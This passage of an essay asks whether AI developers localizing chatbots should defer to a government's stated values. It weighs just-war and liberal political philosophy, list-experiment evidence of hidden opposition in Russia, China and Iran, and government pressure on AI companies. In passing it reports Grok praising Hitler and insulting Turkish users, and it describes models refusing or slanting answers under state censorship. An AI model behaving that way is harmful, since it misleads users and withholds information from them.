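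Marenia passes this test easily, because nobody there is in revolt and the law reflects most Marenians' moral outlook. A developer that followed Walzer's rule would presume that the government fits the people.

David Luban, one of the four critics, thought the threshold far too high. In *Just War and Human Rights* (1980), he argued that states' rights derive from human rights, so countries owe non-intervention only to legitimate states. He also argued that there can be clear evidence that a state lacks its members' consent. In a rejoinder published the same year, *The Romance of the Nation State*, he called the unified nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict and repression.

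Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, quotes Luban's sketch of ordinary oppression in a medium-sized dictatorship. Each year the police execute dozens of people, torture hundreds and imprison thousands, while millions behave cautiously because they know the consequences of a slip. Luban asked why the jails are so full if the people and their government are united. For localization, the cautious millions matter even more than the prisoners, because they obey the law and keep quiet, so from abroad they look exactly like people who agree with their government.

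Luban also asked why foreigners should presume their own ignorance when scholars, travellers, expatriates and spies have written extensively about the most remote countries. AI developers have even more evidence, including opinion surveys from much of the world. Walzer could reply that outsiders still miss a great deal, as they did in the Shah's Iran, where revolution arose suddenly from previously invisible feeling. That is true, but it also weakens the case for deference. A company that built a chatbot around the Shah's stated values in 1977, presuming they were the country's, would have chosen values that Iranians were about to reject.

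Walzer and Luban disagreed most concretely about Nicaragua. The Sandinista rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in September 1978 and won another in the summer of 1979. Luban took the uprising as clear evidence that the state lacked consent and, by Walzer's account, would have had foreigners rescue the rebels in 1978. Walzer answered that the months between the campaigns were valuable because the defeated rebels had to win over new allies, who made them commit to the kind of regime they would create. A foreign rescue would have cut this bargaining short.

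Walzer has the stronger argument about whether to send an army. But those months were valuable because Nicaraguans were recruiting, bargaining and drafting commitments against their government's wishes. A writing assistant that followed Somoza's stated values would have refused to help them.

Charles Beitz, another of the four, objected that countries had become too interdependent to count as separate arenas of political life. Walzer replied that what happens inside a country still depends mainly on local politics, as the histories of Cuba and Iran showed. Both points still hold for AI. A few companies' chatbots now reach people nearly everywhere, a kind of interdependence neither philosopher had in mind, but Marenians will still live under whatever government their own politics produces.

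Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, found Walzer's use of "fit" ambiguous. Walzer first treats fit as something outsiders must presume, then as the standard for a government's legitimacy, and later as a fact that can hold even when the government is illegitimate.

The ambiguity matters for localization. Foreign officials can act on a presumption without knowing whether it is true, because they only have to refrain from invading. Walzer describes it as a rule that they must act *as if* the state were legitimate. But a developer that wants a chatbot to reflect Marenian values needs to know what Marenians think about divorce, and it can't learn that from a rule about how to treat their ruler.

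Walzer answers all four critics by defending politics, arguing that rights become enforceable only where a community has come to recognize them. That takes a slow, messy and often brutal struggle, which Walzer thinks philosophers are too eager to skip. Individuals have a right against foreigners to a state of their own, and Walzer thinks that without it, their right against their own officials to political and civil liberty is meaningless.

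This argument is a good reason not to invade Marenia, but a poor one for adopting its ruler's values. Walzer treats a government as merely the citizens' instrument, and holds that citizens have obligations to one another but none to a tyrant. He also denies that he is permitting governments to violate anyone's rights, and says only that a philosopher's disapproval doesn't justify a war.

### Asian governments and "Asian values"

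Governments themselves have also claimed to speak for their cultures. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian states preparing for a UN conference on human rights accepted that these rights are universal. But they asked the world to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion, and they stressed sovereignty and non-interference. Around the same time, leaders such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia argued that Asian societies put order, family and community ahead of individual liberty.

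This argument has some merit, since chatbots' advice is on average too individualist for the countries in Jeripity Venkata's study, though not for Japan. But Asian human rights groups met in Bangkok shortly before the governments did, and in their own declaration they rejected the idea that defending human rights in another country infringes its sovereignty. Both the groups and the governments claimed to speak for Asians, and a developer that deferred to the state would not have heard the groups.

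The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known reply in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. Sen pointed out that Asia contains about 60 percent of the world's people, who have no single set of values. The Indian emperor Ashoka promoted religious toleration in the third century BC, as did the Mughal emperor Akbar in the sixteenth century. Even Confucius, whom defenders of authority often cite, advised telling a ruler the truth though it might offend. Western tradition has many authoritarians too, so comparing Asia's most authoritarian thinkers with Europe's most liberal ones proves very little.

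This shows that a government announcing "our values" has selected them from a long argument in which other people from the same country took the other side. It doesn't show that most Asians are liberals. The selected values can even be used against the government. Freedom and democracy are both on China's official list of core socialist values, and a dissenter could quote them as easily as an official could.

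Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, defend governments more modestly, suggesting that a country's rules on online content typically express the majority's values, which are often close to those of its leaders, "though not always". That seems a reasonable guess for rules about pornography but much less so for rules about insulting the leaders. Surveys can test some of this claim, though with difficulty.

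Hou and Green also warn that AI that aligns a population with its government will only empower oppressive autocracies. A government may state values because its people hold them, or because it wishes they did. In the second case, a chatbot that follows those values pressures people to change their own, much as a foreign chatbot would.

This difference is easy to lose once values become an item in a budget. Singh and Sengupta score a country's AI sovereignty by adding up its capacity in data, computing power, control of models and "normative alignment", meaning local languages, values and cultural priorities. Policymakers choose how much weight each one gets. The score for normative alignment is

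N = 1 − e^(−ax)

where *x* is what the government spends on it and *a* is how much capacity each unit of spending delivers. The score rises with spending, quickly at first and then more slowly, whatever norms the money buys. A government could consult its villages or train a model on the president's speeches, and if it spent equally much and equally efficiently, it would earn the same score. Singh and Sengupta do ask whose values a sovereign system contains and with what democratic legitimacy, but there is no term for the answer in their formula.

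### What a government must do to earn toleration

John Rawls, probably the most influential liberal philosopher of the twentieth century, was more willing than Luban to defer to non-liberal governments, but only if their societies were "decent". In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) argues that liberal societies should tolerate decent ones, which means recognizing them as equal members of international society as well as not using military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make them change. He thinks that insisting every society be liberal would wound people's self-respect and breed resentment, and that decent societies are more likely to reform if others respect them.

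Rawls illustrates this with Kazanistan, an invented Muslim country. Islam is the favoured religion there, and only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but members of other faiths practise without fear, have most civic rights and can hold senior ranks in the army. If Kazanistan wanted a chatbot whose advice on family life started from Islamic assumptions, a developer that accepted Rawls's view would have little reason to object, as long as the chatbot also served the minorities properly.

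A decent society must be peaceful and protect basic human rights, including subsistence, freedom from slavery and a measure of religious freedom. Its officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common good. It need not hold one-person, one-vote elections, but it must consult its people through bodies that represent the groups they belong to. For groups that have long been oppressed, such as women, Rawls suggests choosing most representatives from those whose rights the society has violated. A decent society must also let people emigrate and help them do so.

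Rawls insists that the government take dissent seriously and reply conscientiously. Dissenters who find the reply inadequate may protest again, as long as they explain why, and officials may not dismiss them as incompetent. Rawls writes about peoples instead of states partly because states traditionally claimed the right to do as they liked with the population inside their borders, a claim he thinks is wrong. An earlier essay with the same title, Rawls (1993), rules out tyrannical and dictatorial regimes as members in good standing.

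Marenia forbids criticism of its ruler, which is enough to keep it from qualifying as decent in Rawls's sense. Even if its ruler respected most human rights, Marenia would still not qualify if its people had no meaningful part in political decisions. Rawls calls such a country a benevolent absolutism. Some real rules, such as the UAE's fines for disrespecting the system of governance and China's ban on harming the national image, are also hard to reconcile with a government's duty to answer its critics.

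A defender of these governments could point out that Rawls allows limits on dissent. It has to stay within the society's basic idea of the common good, and it can come through recognized groups at set stages of a consultation, so a decent society might restrict a lone pamphleteer. China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE also all have consultative assemblies. Rawls anticipated this kind of reply in a footnote, noting that rulers in Islamic political institutions have often used consultation to secure their subjects' loyalty or to measure the strength of the opposition. An assembly counts only if officials have to respond to what people tell them there.

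Some liberals think Rawls still concedes too much, because a theory about peoples gives dissenting individuals and minorities little protection. But Rawls offers less support for deferring to the state than he first appears to. He doesn't claim that any decent hierarchical people exists. And a government that met his conditions for decency would already listen and reply to its critics, so it would have little reason to want a chatbot that refused to help people criticize it.

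### Law, access and the foreign company

A defender of deference can argue from necessity, without claiming that governments represent their people. Only governments can make law, and Singh and Sengupta observe that only governments have the formal authority to enforce AI sovereignty. A company can look up a statute, but it has no office to ask what "the Marenian people" require, and rival preachers and activists will give it incompatible answers.

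This is a good reason to take law seriously, but a list of official values often doesn't specify what a company must do. Necessity justifies deferring only to what the law requires.

The argument from access is that users may lose the service if a company refuses to defer. China's regulators can have foreign chatbots that break the rules blocked, and users would then lose their help with homework, a diagnosis or a funeral. Dissenters might lose the most, because they would be left with products that the state controls more tightly. When Google stopped censoring its search results in mainland China in 2010 and sent users to its Hong Kong site, it lost most of its share of the Chinese search market, and the domestic companies that took its place went on censoring.

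This argument justifies more deference in some cases than in others. Some governments that threaten to block a service are bluffing, particularly those that want the technology badly. In some countries, people who lose one chatbot will switch to another foreign one or run a downloaded model at home, while in others they will have only a state product. The compliant version also may not be worth having. A chatbot that declines to discuss the ruler but is honest about medicines is probably better than none, but one whose operator must report people who ask for flyers, as a Chinese provider may have to, could be worse than none for the people reported. Making a concession to avoid a block also teaches the government that such threats work.

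A company that complies only to keep access to a country would also build a different product from one that defers to its government. It has reason to concede only what keeps the service available. If the regulator allowed it, the company would have its AI refuse openly rather than slant answers covertly, and it would lift the restriction as soon as it could. A company that defers regards the government's values as the right ones for the country, so it has no reason to limit its concessions. The argument from access therefore supports a reluctant and visible compromise, which falls short of deference.

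The last practical argument is that if the government doesn't decide, a foreign company will. Developers probably find this argument the most uncomfortable. Walzer put a similar challenge to the critics. He argued that rights assign the authority to make decisions, and that anyone who wants to override a community's choices has to explain why foreign officials or future "global bureaucrats" should have that authority. An AI company has an even weaker claim to it, because Marenians didn't elect its directors and can't remove them, and its main motive, as Hou and Green note of companies in general, is often to make money.

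This is a strong objection to a company that imposes its own values, but it doesn't establish that the government should decide, because the company could consult the population or let each user choose. Deference also leaves the company with decisions to make. Chinese providers have to choose most of their own forbidden keywords, so even a firm that tries only to follow orders makes thousands of small political judgments in private. Because the state punishes it for allowing too much, it will tend to forbid more than the state asked.

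### From leaving a country alone to building what it orders

Even if all these objections failed, and foreigners had to treat Marenia's ruler as the voice of the Marenians, their duty not to interfere would not require them to help the ruler. A foreign printer who ought not to flood Marenia with pamphlets is not therefore obliged to print the ruler's portraits. The printer may take the job, but any obligation to do it would come from the contract. The same goes for a company that builds an assistant for a government's own staff, such as the planned Emirati version of ChatGPT.

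Walzer's theory counts against some of this work. Walzer writes that rebels with majority support need only "that there be no help for the government". The Sandinistas asked foreigners only for equipment to match what the government was getting. Once one foreign power has joined a civil war, Walzer allows others to assist the opposing side. Foreign help distorts the result because its strength has nothing to do with the history and culture of the country it affects. Walzer had weapons in mind, not chatbots. But Marenia probably couldn't train a capable model that keeps criticism of the ruler out of millions of private conversations, and a foreign developer that supplies one has given the ruler a power that Marenian society did not produce.

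International law does impose a positive duty on states, but they owe it to peoples. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states should take positive action to help peoples realize self-determination, including peoples who have been unable to exercise it. The committee also wanted each government to describe the political processes that let its people exercise the right in practice, rather than simply announce that they had decided. It complained that many governments ignored the article on this right or mentioned only their election laws.

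These philosophers would also permit a company to turn down a contract to censor political speech, which is much milder than the pressure they allow states to apply. Walzer does not object to every attempt by one state to influence another, and he does not rule out diplomatic and economic pressure. Mueller explains that Rawls would have decent and liberal peoples begin by publicly criticizing a regime that violates human rights. If that failed, they could deny it economic assistance and exclude it from arrangements that benefit their members.

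Defenders of deference reasonably reply that a developer can't avoid interfering by doing nothing, as an army can. Any model it offers in Marenia will have some values, and if the developer changes nothing, those will be the American-leaning ones that Haslett and colleagues found.

That is correct, and it means that neither side can settle the matter by appealing to non-interference. But a developer can reduce its own pressure on Marenians without adding pressure from their ruler. It can teach the model local customs, stop it from treating an arranged marriage as a problem to escape, and have it explain how Marenians with different views see a question. These changes make the model less foreign, and the developer can make them without the government's permission or its list of forbidden subjects.

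### The request that suits the argument best

Of the three requests from Marenia, the one about the neighbour's funeral raises the fewest objections to deferring to the government, but only because nobody disputes the answer, so deferring would not change it.

Of the contested requests, the one about same-sex relationships is where the argument for deference is strongest. The law, the main religion and majority opinion all agree, so it is at least plausible that the state's values match the people's. There is also real outside pressure, since a foreign model may treat the liberal view of sexuality as the obvious one. If a Marenian asks for advice about a family quarrel over the subject, a developer has good reason to keep the model from assuming that the liberal relatives are right.

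The user in the example, however, asked for the best case for changing the law. Walzer holds that anyone, including foreigners, may argue about how a country should be governed as long as they leave the action to its citizens, and here a citizen requested the argument. Officials in Rawls's decent society would have to listen to it and reply. So even on this question, deference supports changing what the model assumes but only weakly supports refusing the request.

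The argument fits the case of the flyer worst. A people can decide things through its state only if its members can tell the state it is wrong, and the rule against the flyer prevents that. The rule also removes much of the evidence that could show whether the Marenians share the ruler's values.

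## Whether a government speaks for its people

Walzer argues that foreigners should presume that a government fits its people. A developer adapting a model to Marenia doesn't have to presume this, because "Marenians share their ruler's values" is a factual claim that a survey can test. But people may not answer honestly if they could lose their job or freedom for it, so much of the research on opinion in authoritarian countries tries to determine how far to trust survey answers.

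### Counting opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for stating a view one does not hold, in public or to a pollster, because of pressure. A Marenian shopkeeper who despises the ruler but hangs the ruler's portrait in the window is falsifying a preference, whereas leaving the window bare would only keep the opinion private.

Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* explains how this pretence can keep a society from changing for decades and then suddenly collapse. Each portrait makes the ruler look more popular, which makes it riskier for the next shopkeeper not to hang one. But people differ in how many others must take their portraits down before they will do the same. If some small event prompts the boldest few to act, slightly less bold people follow, and support that looked nearly unanimous can vanish within weeks.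 Kuran used this theory to explain why the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. A developer that learned a country's values from its newspapers and approval ratings would be learning what people say in public, which may differ from what they believe.

Researchers try to measure this pretence with a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without stating it. Suppose pollsters divide 1,000 Marenians at random into two groups of 500. They show the first group three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy football", and ask each person how many are true of them, but not which ones. The average is 1.40. The second group sees the same statements plus "I support the ruler", and its average is 2.05. Because the groups were chosen at random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages, so the extra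 0.65 must come from the added statement. About 65 percent of Marenians therefore support the ruler. If 90 percent said they did when asked directly, about 25 percentage points of that support were pretence.

The method assumes that the added statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that people report their totals truthfully. *Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out both assumptions while adapting the method to AI models. Answers also stop being anonymous when someone agrees with none of the statements or all of them. A Marenian who answers "none" to the longer list reveals that she doesn't support the ruler, so she may say "one" instead.

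List experiments are also imprecise, because each answer mixes several opinions and only half the sample sees the sensitive statement. The political scientists Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled 30 years of them in 2020. According to the corrected figures in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people gives a better estimate than a direct question only if pressure distorts the direct answers by more than 5.6 percentage points. Across 21 studies, people asked directly overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14.2 points, well above that threshold, though the amount varied widely.

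### Putin's popularity

Russia is the best-studied case in which a ruler's popularity seems to be largely real. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports a January 2015 survey in which Russians shown a list of three politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, while those whose list also included Vladimir Putin said they supported 1.92. The difference implies 81 percent support for Putin, compared with 86 percent when the same pollster asked directly. With about 1,600 people surveyed, that five-point gap could be due to chance.

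Fear of admitting opposition could still have hidden some of it. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, an earlier PONARS Eurasia memo by the same team, calculates that Putin's support would fall to between 44 and 47 percent if everyone who claimed to support exactly one politician on the longer list really supported none. This worst case is very unlikely, since it requires that nobody supported Putin alone, but it shows how much the estimate depends on respondents who reported supporting few politicians.

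When the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the gap had grown to between 9 and 23 points. The team also ran placebo lists, which replaced Putin with someone Russians could safely dislike, such as Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader. Support for Castro fell too, so the wider gap may not mean that Russians were hiding more as the state became more repressive.

| Politician | Survey | Support when asked directly (%) | Support in list experiment (%) |
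|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86 | 79–81 |
| Castro | March 2015 | 60 | 51 |
| Putin | March 2021 | 63 | 40–44 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56 | 34 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22 | 23 |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84 | 55–63 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54 | 23–40 |

People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, whoever is on it. Frye and colleagues therefore think Putin is probably about as popular as the polls suggest, though they can't rule out that some people only pretend to support him. But apparent support for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had just jailed, stayed level. If lists lower everyone's apparent support, then more Russians backed him than would admit it.

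Approval in direct polls has stayed high since then. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, recorded approval of 85 to 87 percent in 2024, according to IStories (2024). But people can approve of a ruler without supporting everything the ruler does. In *Solid support or secret dissent?*, Chapkovski and Schaub ran an online list experiment about the invasion of Ukraine with 3,000 Russians in 2022. Support for the war was 68 percent when they asked directly and 53 percent in the list experiment. Some of that difference may again be due to the list experiment undercounting support.

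A defender of deference can fairly say that Putin's government passes the test that critics set for it. But even sincere support can depend on how popular people think a leader is. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Russians who learned that Putin was less popular than they had thought became less supportive of him. A state that controls the news can therefore create some of the support that surveys later measure. And if 13 percent of Russian adults disapprove of Putin, that is still around 15 million people, some of whom might want an AI's help with a political flyer.

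### Concealed opposition in China

Surveys that ask Chinese people directly find that around 90 percent support the Communist Party. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares several studies, including one in which Carter, Carter and Schick asked both directly and through list experiments. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November, using quotas to match the census by age, gender, income and province.

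In the June survey, 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the estimate from the lists was between 65 and 70 percent. Agreement that the government works for the people was 91 percent when asked directly and about 65 percent in the lists. Agreement that China's system of government is best was 86 percent when asked directly and just over 50 percent in the lists. When the researchers asked people who would not protest why not, only 8 percent cited fear of the consequences. Based on the lists, fear kept nearly 40 percent of respondents from protesting.

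Undercounting could explain part of the fall in support. The Russian team also tried lists made of statements, as the Chinese study did, and Castro's support dropped by 31 points, as much as Xi's. But undercounting lowers every estimate, so it can't explain why the number of people who admitted fear went up.

Careless answers could push both results in the observed directions. When the list grows by one statement, the average random answer rises by half a point, which moves every estimate towards 50 percent. But random answers would lower 91 percent to 65 only if more than 60 percent of respondents gave them, which is hard to believe because the fastest and slowest tenths of the sample were dropped. The two errors together could still explain much of the gap, so the study shows that many Chinese people hide opposition but not exactly how many.

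Other studies give higher and lower figures. Wenfang Tang found only 4 points of exaggeration in face-to-face interviews around 2013, but some respondents may have counted on their fingers in front of the interviewer. Later list experiments in Hickel's comparison estimate that between 62 and 77 percent of people trust or support the national government or its leaders. Instead of using lists, Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, look for patterns in people's answers to many ordinary questions, which might separate sincere supporters from people who are pretending.

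Every estimate of support in Hickel's comparison is a majority, which weakens the view that the Chinese government speaks only for itself. Carter and colleagues regard their estimates as upper limits, however, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list experiment either. The estimates also weaken the case for deferring to the government, since a model built on the official picture would treat roughly a third of the country as a fringe.

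Ethnic minorities in China may conceal the most opposition. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, minority respondents expressed more loyalty than the Han majority, but in the list experiment their support for Xi was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the Han. A list experiment of this size can barely detect a difference that large between two groups, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a developer that relied on ordinary polls would be most wrong about the views of minorities, who have the most to fear.

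### Iran's census and its believers

Iran has the widest known gap between what a government officially says about its people and what they say anonymously. Its census counts 99.5 percent of the population as Muslim. The Conversation's *Iran's secular shift* contrasts that figure with a June 2020 online survey, GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (2020). Only 32 percent of respondents described themselves as Shia Muslims and 5 percent as Sunni, while 22 percent chose "none" and 9 percent "atheist". GAMAAN is a non-profit research group registered in the Netherlands, and two of its researchers wrote the article.

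The survey's weakness is that people chose to take part. The researchers analyzed nearly 40,000 responses, but young, educated city-dwellers were so overrepresented that some answers had to count far more than others. The weighted result is only about as precise as one from a random sample of 1,911 people. Weighting also can't correct for unmeasured differences. For example, unbelievers may have been more willing to answer a foreign survey about religion.

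Almost 8 percent of respondents called themselves Zoroastrian, the main religion of Iran before Islam, which looks plainly wrong if taken literally. Christianity Today calculates that this would mean millions of people, whereas the 2011 census counted 25,000. It relays the suggestion that many of these respondents were expressing Persian nationalism. The World Values Survey, which interviewed people face to face, found in 2020 that more than nine in ten Iranians called themselves Muslim. Some were presumably being careful, and others may think of Islam as the community they were born into, whatever they believe.

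About 40 percent of the survey's respondents chose some Muslim label. If unbelievers and members of other faiths were four times as likely as Muslims to take part, the true figure would be roughly 73 percent. The census figure would be right only if they were nearly 300 times as likely. So the official figure is probably a poor guide to belief, but the survey's 40 percent isn't a reliable estimate either.

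Iranians' views on what the state should enforce matter more for localization. In the same survey, 78 percent believed in God, but only 14 percent thought the law should always follow religious prescriptions, and 68 percent wanted such prescriptions kept out of the law even if religious people were the majority. About 35 percent at least occasionally drank alcohol, which Iranian law forbids to Muslims. According to Christianity Today, 73 percent opposed mandatory head covering. A developer therefore could not tell from even an accurate census whether Iranians want a chatbot that enforces religious rules.

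GAMAAN's later surveys are about politics. *Iranians' Political Preferences in 2024* (Maleki, 2025) draws on 77,216 respondents inside Iran, and after weighting, the sample was as precise as a random sample of 20,492. Only around 20 percent wanted the Islamic Republic to remain in power, according to Iran International's *Majority of Iranians reject Islamic Republic, survey finds* (2025).

The latest wave ran from 20 to 27 June 2026. About a quarter of the weighted sample of 31,450 people in GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and [39-Day] War* (2026) said they had joined the street protests that January. The true share may be lower, because the survey reached people through tools for getting around internet censorship, which opponents of the government have an extra reason to install, and because people may exaggerate their part in a famous event. Even half the reported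 share would be extraordinary in a country where protesting can be fatal.

### What Saudi husbands thought of each other

The pressure doesn't always come from a government. In a 2020 study, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be able to work outside the home. In private, 87 percent agreed, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others in the room would agree.

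The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure and offered all of them a service that would help their wives find jobs. Of the men who heard the figure, 32 percent signed their wives up, compared with 23 percent of the others. Some months later, the wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

The survey covered only young men in one city and no women. Agreeing that women should be able to work is also easier than helping one's own wife to do it, as the modest sign-up rates show. Still, the experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion, which few surveys of this kind do. A chatbot that learned Saudi family values from what men did and said in public would have misjudged these men's views, and by repeating the apparent norm it would have helped to keep them misjudging each other's.

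The Saudi government was already encouraging women to take jobs, so its stated policy was closer to the men's private views than visible custom was. On this one question, a developer that followed the state would have matched those views better than one that followed what everybody seemed to think.

### Political rules and moral rules

Governments that punish homosexuality have a stronger case when they claim public support. In the 2018–2019 wave of surveys by the Arab Barometer research network, 26 percent of Algerians called homosexuality acceptable, as did 21 percent of Moroccans, 7 percent of Jordanians and 6 percent of Lebanese. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites the Arab Barometer among several surveys that find majorities, often very large, rejecting homosexuality across much of the Middle East, Africa and parts of Eurasia.

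Some people who accept homosexuality surely hid it from interviewers. But even if this lowered measured acceptance by around 24 points, as much as people exaggerate support for a regime in the worse half of typical cases, actual acceptance would be no higher than half in Algeria and well below half in the other three countries. The main limitation is that this wave did not include Saudi Arabia or the UAE, where pollsters have much less freedom, so it offers no direct evidence about the two Gulf states whose rules matter most for AI.

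In Blair, Coppock and Moor's averages, respondents overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14.2 points. For attitudes to gay people, the *Errata* put the average distortion at between 1 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But almost all the studies of attitudes to gay people took place in the United States, where people don't risk prison for their answers, so they don't show how honestly Jordanians answer. The averages are therefore weak evidence that governments represent their people fairly well on morals, even if they misrepresent them on politics.

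Iran breaks the pattern, since its widest measured gap is over religion. The Iranian state punishes people for leaving Islam, so religious questions there are as dangerous as political ones are in China. The size of the gap probably depends less on the subject than on the danger of answering honestly.

Still, a rule like the one against the flyer hides whether people agree with it, while a ban on alcohol doesn't stop anyone from telling a pollster that the ban is foolish. A developer can therefore trust a government's claims about morals more than its claims about its own popularity, as long as people there can openly disagree about morals.

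An accurate description of a people's values can still be a bad basis for a chatbot. Kazeev and Phan point to World Values Survey answers from Iraq and Lebanon, where fewer than half of respondents said that taking a bribe in the course of one's duties is never justifiable, though both countries ban bribery. Few people would want a chatbot to follow the respondents instead of the law and advise an official on how large a bribe to take. Even when a government shares its people's values, a developer still has to decide separately whether to build them in.

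### When elected governments object to an answer

Kuran regarded the secret ballot as democracy's built-in remedy for preference falsification, because a voter who has praised the government all year can still vote against it in private. An elected government therefore has a much better claim to speak for its people than Marenia's ruler does. But elected governments also pressure AI companies, sometimes on questions that voters haven't answered.

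In February 2024, an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Its answer was that critics had accused Modi of policies that some experts called fascist. Its answer to the same question about Donald Trump was more guarded. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. In an advisory on 1 March, the ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians "under-tested" or unreliable AI models, and to prevent bias and threats to the electoral process.

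Indian start-ups protested, and Chandrasekhar said the requirement was meant for large platforms. Two weeks later, the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead. The advisory was milder than anything in the Chinese standard, because it had doubtful legal force and open criticism helped to reverse it. But a general election was weeks away, and the government had told companies that it was watching how their models described its leader.

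In July 2025, a Turkish court went further and blocked access to about 50 of Grok's posts. Around the time it praised Hitler, Grok had also begun answering some Turkish users of the social network X with vulgar insults. Its targets included President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

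The order combined a popular demand with a partisan one. Millions of Turks who vote against Erdoğan revere Atatürk, so protecting Atatürk from abuse by a foreign chatbot probably had support across party lines. Protecting Erdoğan from insult mostly serves the president himself. The block at least covered only particular posts and left the rest of Grok available.

The United States government has used its purchasing power to influence the values of AI models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts them. This definition of neutrality is a problem because Americans disagree about DEI largely along party lines. In its favour, the order covers only the government's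 own software, as the Emirati version of ChatGPT was supposed to, and it states that the federal government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. That December, the White House budget office told agencies how to write the truthfulness and neutrality requirements into their contracts.

The government showed less hesitation a year later, in July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions". The policy would apply more widely than a purchasing rule, which affects only what officials use, because the FTC polices what companies sell to everyone.

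In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) objects that the proposal rests on speculation and that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. He also finds its standard, consumers' "reasonable expectations", too vague. A rule against secretly slanting factual answers would be reasonable if officials applied it evenly. The risk is that the party in power decides which slants count, and a company that can't predict the decision has a reason to lean towards that party.

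### What an election authorizes

An election winner usually has the votes of fewer people than the word "majority" suggests. If a party wins 45 percent of the vote and turnout is 65 percent, its share of the whole electorate is

0.45 × 0.65 = 0.2925

or about 29 percent. Seven in ten eligible voters either chose someone else or stayed at home. The governments behind the three cases range on either side of this figure.

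| Election | Winner's share of the vote (%) | Turnout (%) | Share of the electorate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 (Modi's party, the BJP) | 36.6 | 65.8 | 24 |
| United States, 2024 (Trump) | 49.8 | about 64 | 32 |
| Turkey, 2023 run-off (Erdoğan) | 52.2 | 84.2 | 44 |

These figures are only limited evidence that the governments don't speak for their people. People who stay at home are not necessarily opponents, every rival won even fewer votes, and Modi governs with coalition partners whose voters are not in the table. But the figures do show that a developer can't treat the winner's platform as the values of the population, or even of most of it. Voters also choose between whole packages of policies, so if an Indian backed the BJP for its welfare payments, Google can't infer from that vote how they want Modi described.

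A model that took its values from the elected government would have to change them whenever the government changed. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms and to advance equity. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and six months later his order on "woke AI" treated much of the same vocabulary as a defect. A model that followed both presidents would have reversed its position on racial fairness within a few months, when very few Americans had changed theirs. A user asking about a hiring decision would have received different moral guidance before and after the inauguration because Trump had won the national vote by about 1.5 percentage points.

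A defender of elected governments can reasonably reply that elections are still the best mandate available. They put the same choice to every adult, count each vote equally, keep it secret, and let people remove a government that has misjudged them. No survey does all of this, because a pollster chooses the questions and isn't accountable to anyone if they are bad. The votes of 24 percent of the electorate may look like thin support, but they still give India's government a mandate that Google lacks.

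The reply is a good argument about who should make law. If an elected parliament changes the rules on abortion or data protection, a chatbot should give users the new rules, and the company should obey those that apply to it. The reply is also a good argument for letting a government choose, within the law, how its own staff's software behaves. In both cases the next government can undo the change, and citizens can see what it has done.

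It is much weaker as an argument about what a model should tell citizens to value. Democracies don't normally give an election winner authority over what newspapers and teachers may say about the government, and many of their constitutions expressly deny it. One reason is that an election measures opinion well only if voters can hear the case against the people in office. Indians began voting about seven weeks after the March advisory, and some of them, including some who then voted for Modi, probably wanted to ask a chatbot what his critics said.

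## Telling censorship from cultural difference in a model's answers

If a chatbot in Marenia won't discuss the ruler, its developer can call this respect for local culture, while the ruler's critics can call it censorship. The developer needs to know which is true, because it has good reasons to adapt to a culture but much weaker ones to adopt a censor's rules. A test can distinguish the two explanations only if they predict different answers.

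Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under legal compulsion. They count refusals, evasive answers and false answers as signs of censorship, since all three keep information from the user. A company that avoids politics only because it dislikes controversy is not censoring in this sense.

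A difference is cultural when a model answers differently because the people who wrote its training text or rated its answers hold different views, without anyone ordering them to. For example, a Marenian model might give more weight to parents' wishes in advice about marriage.

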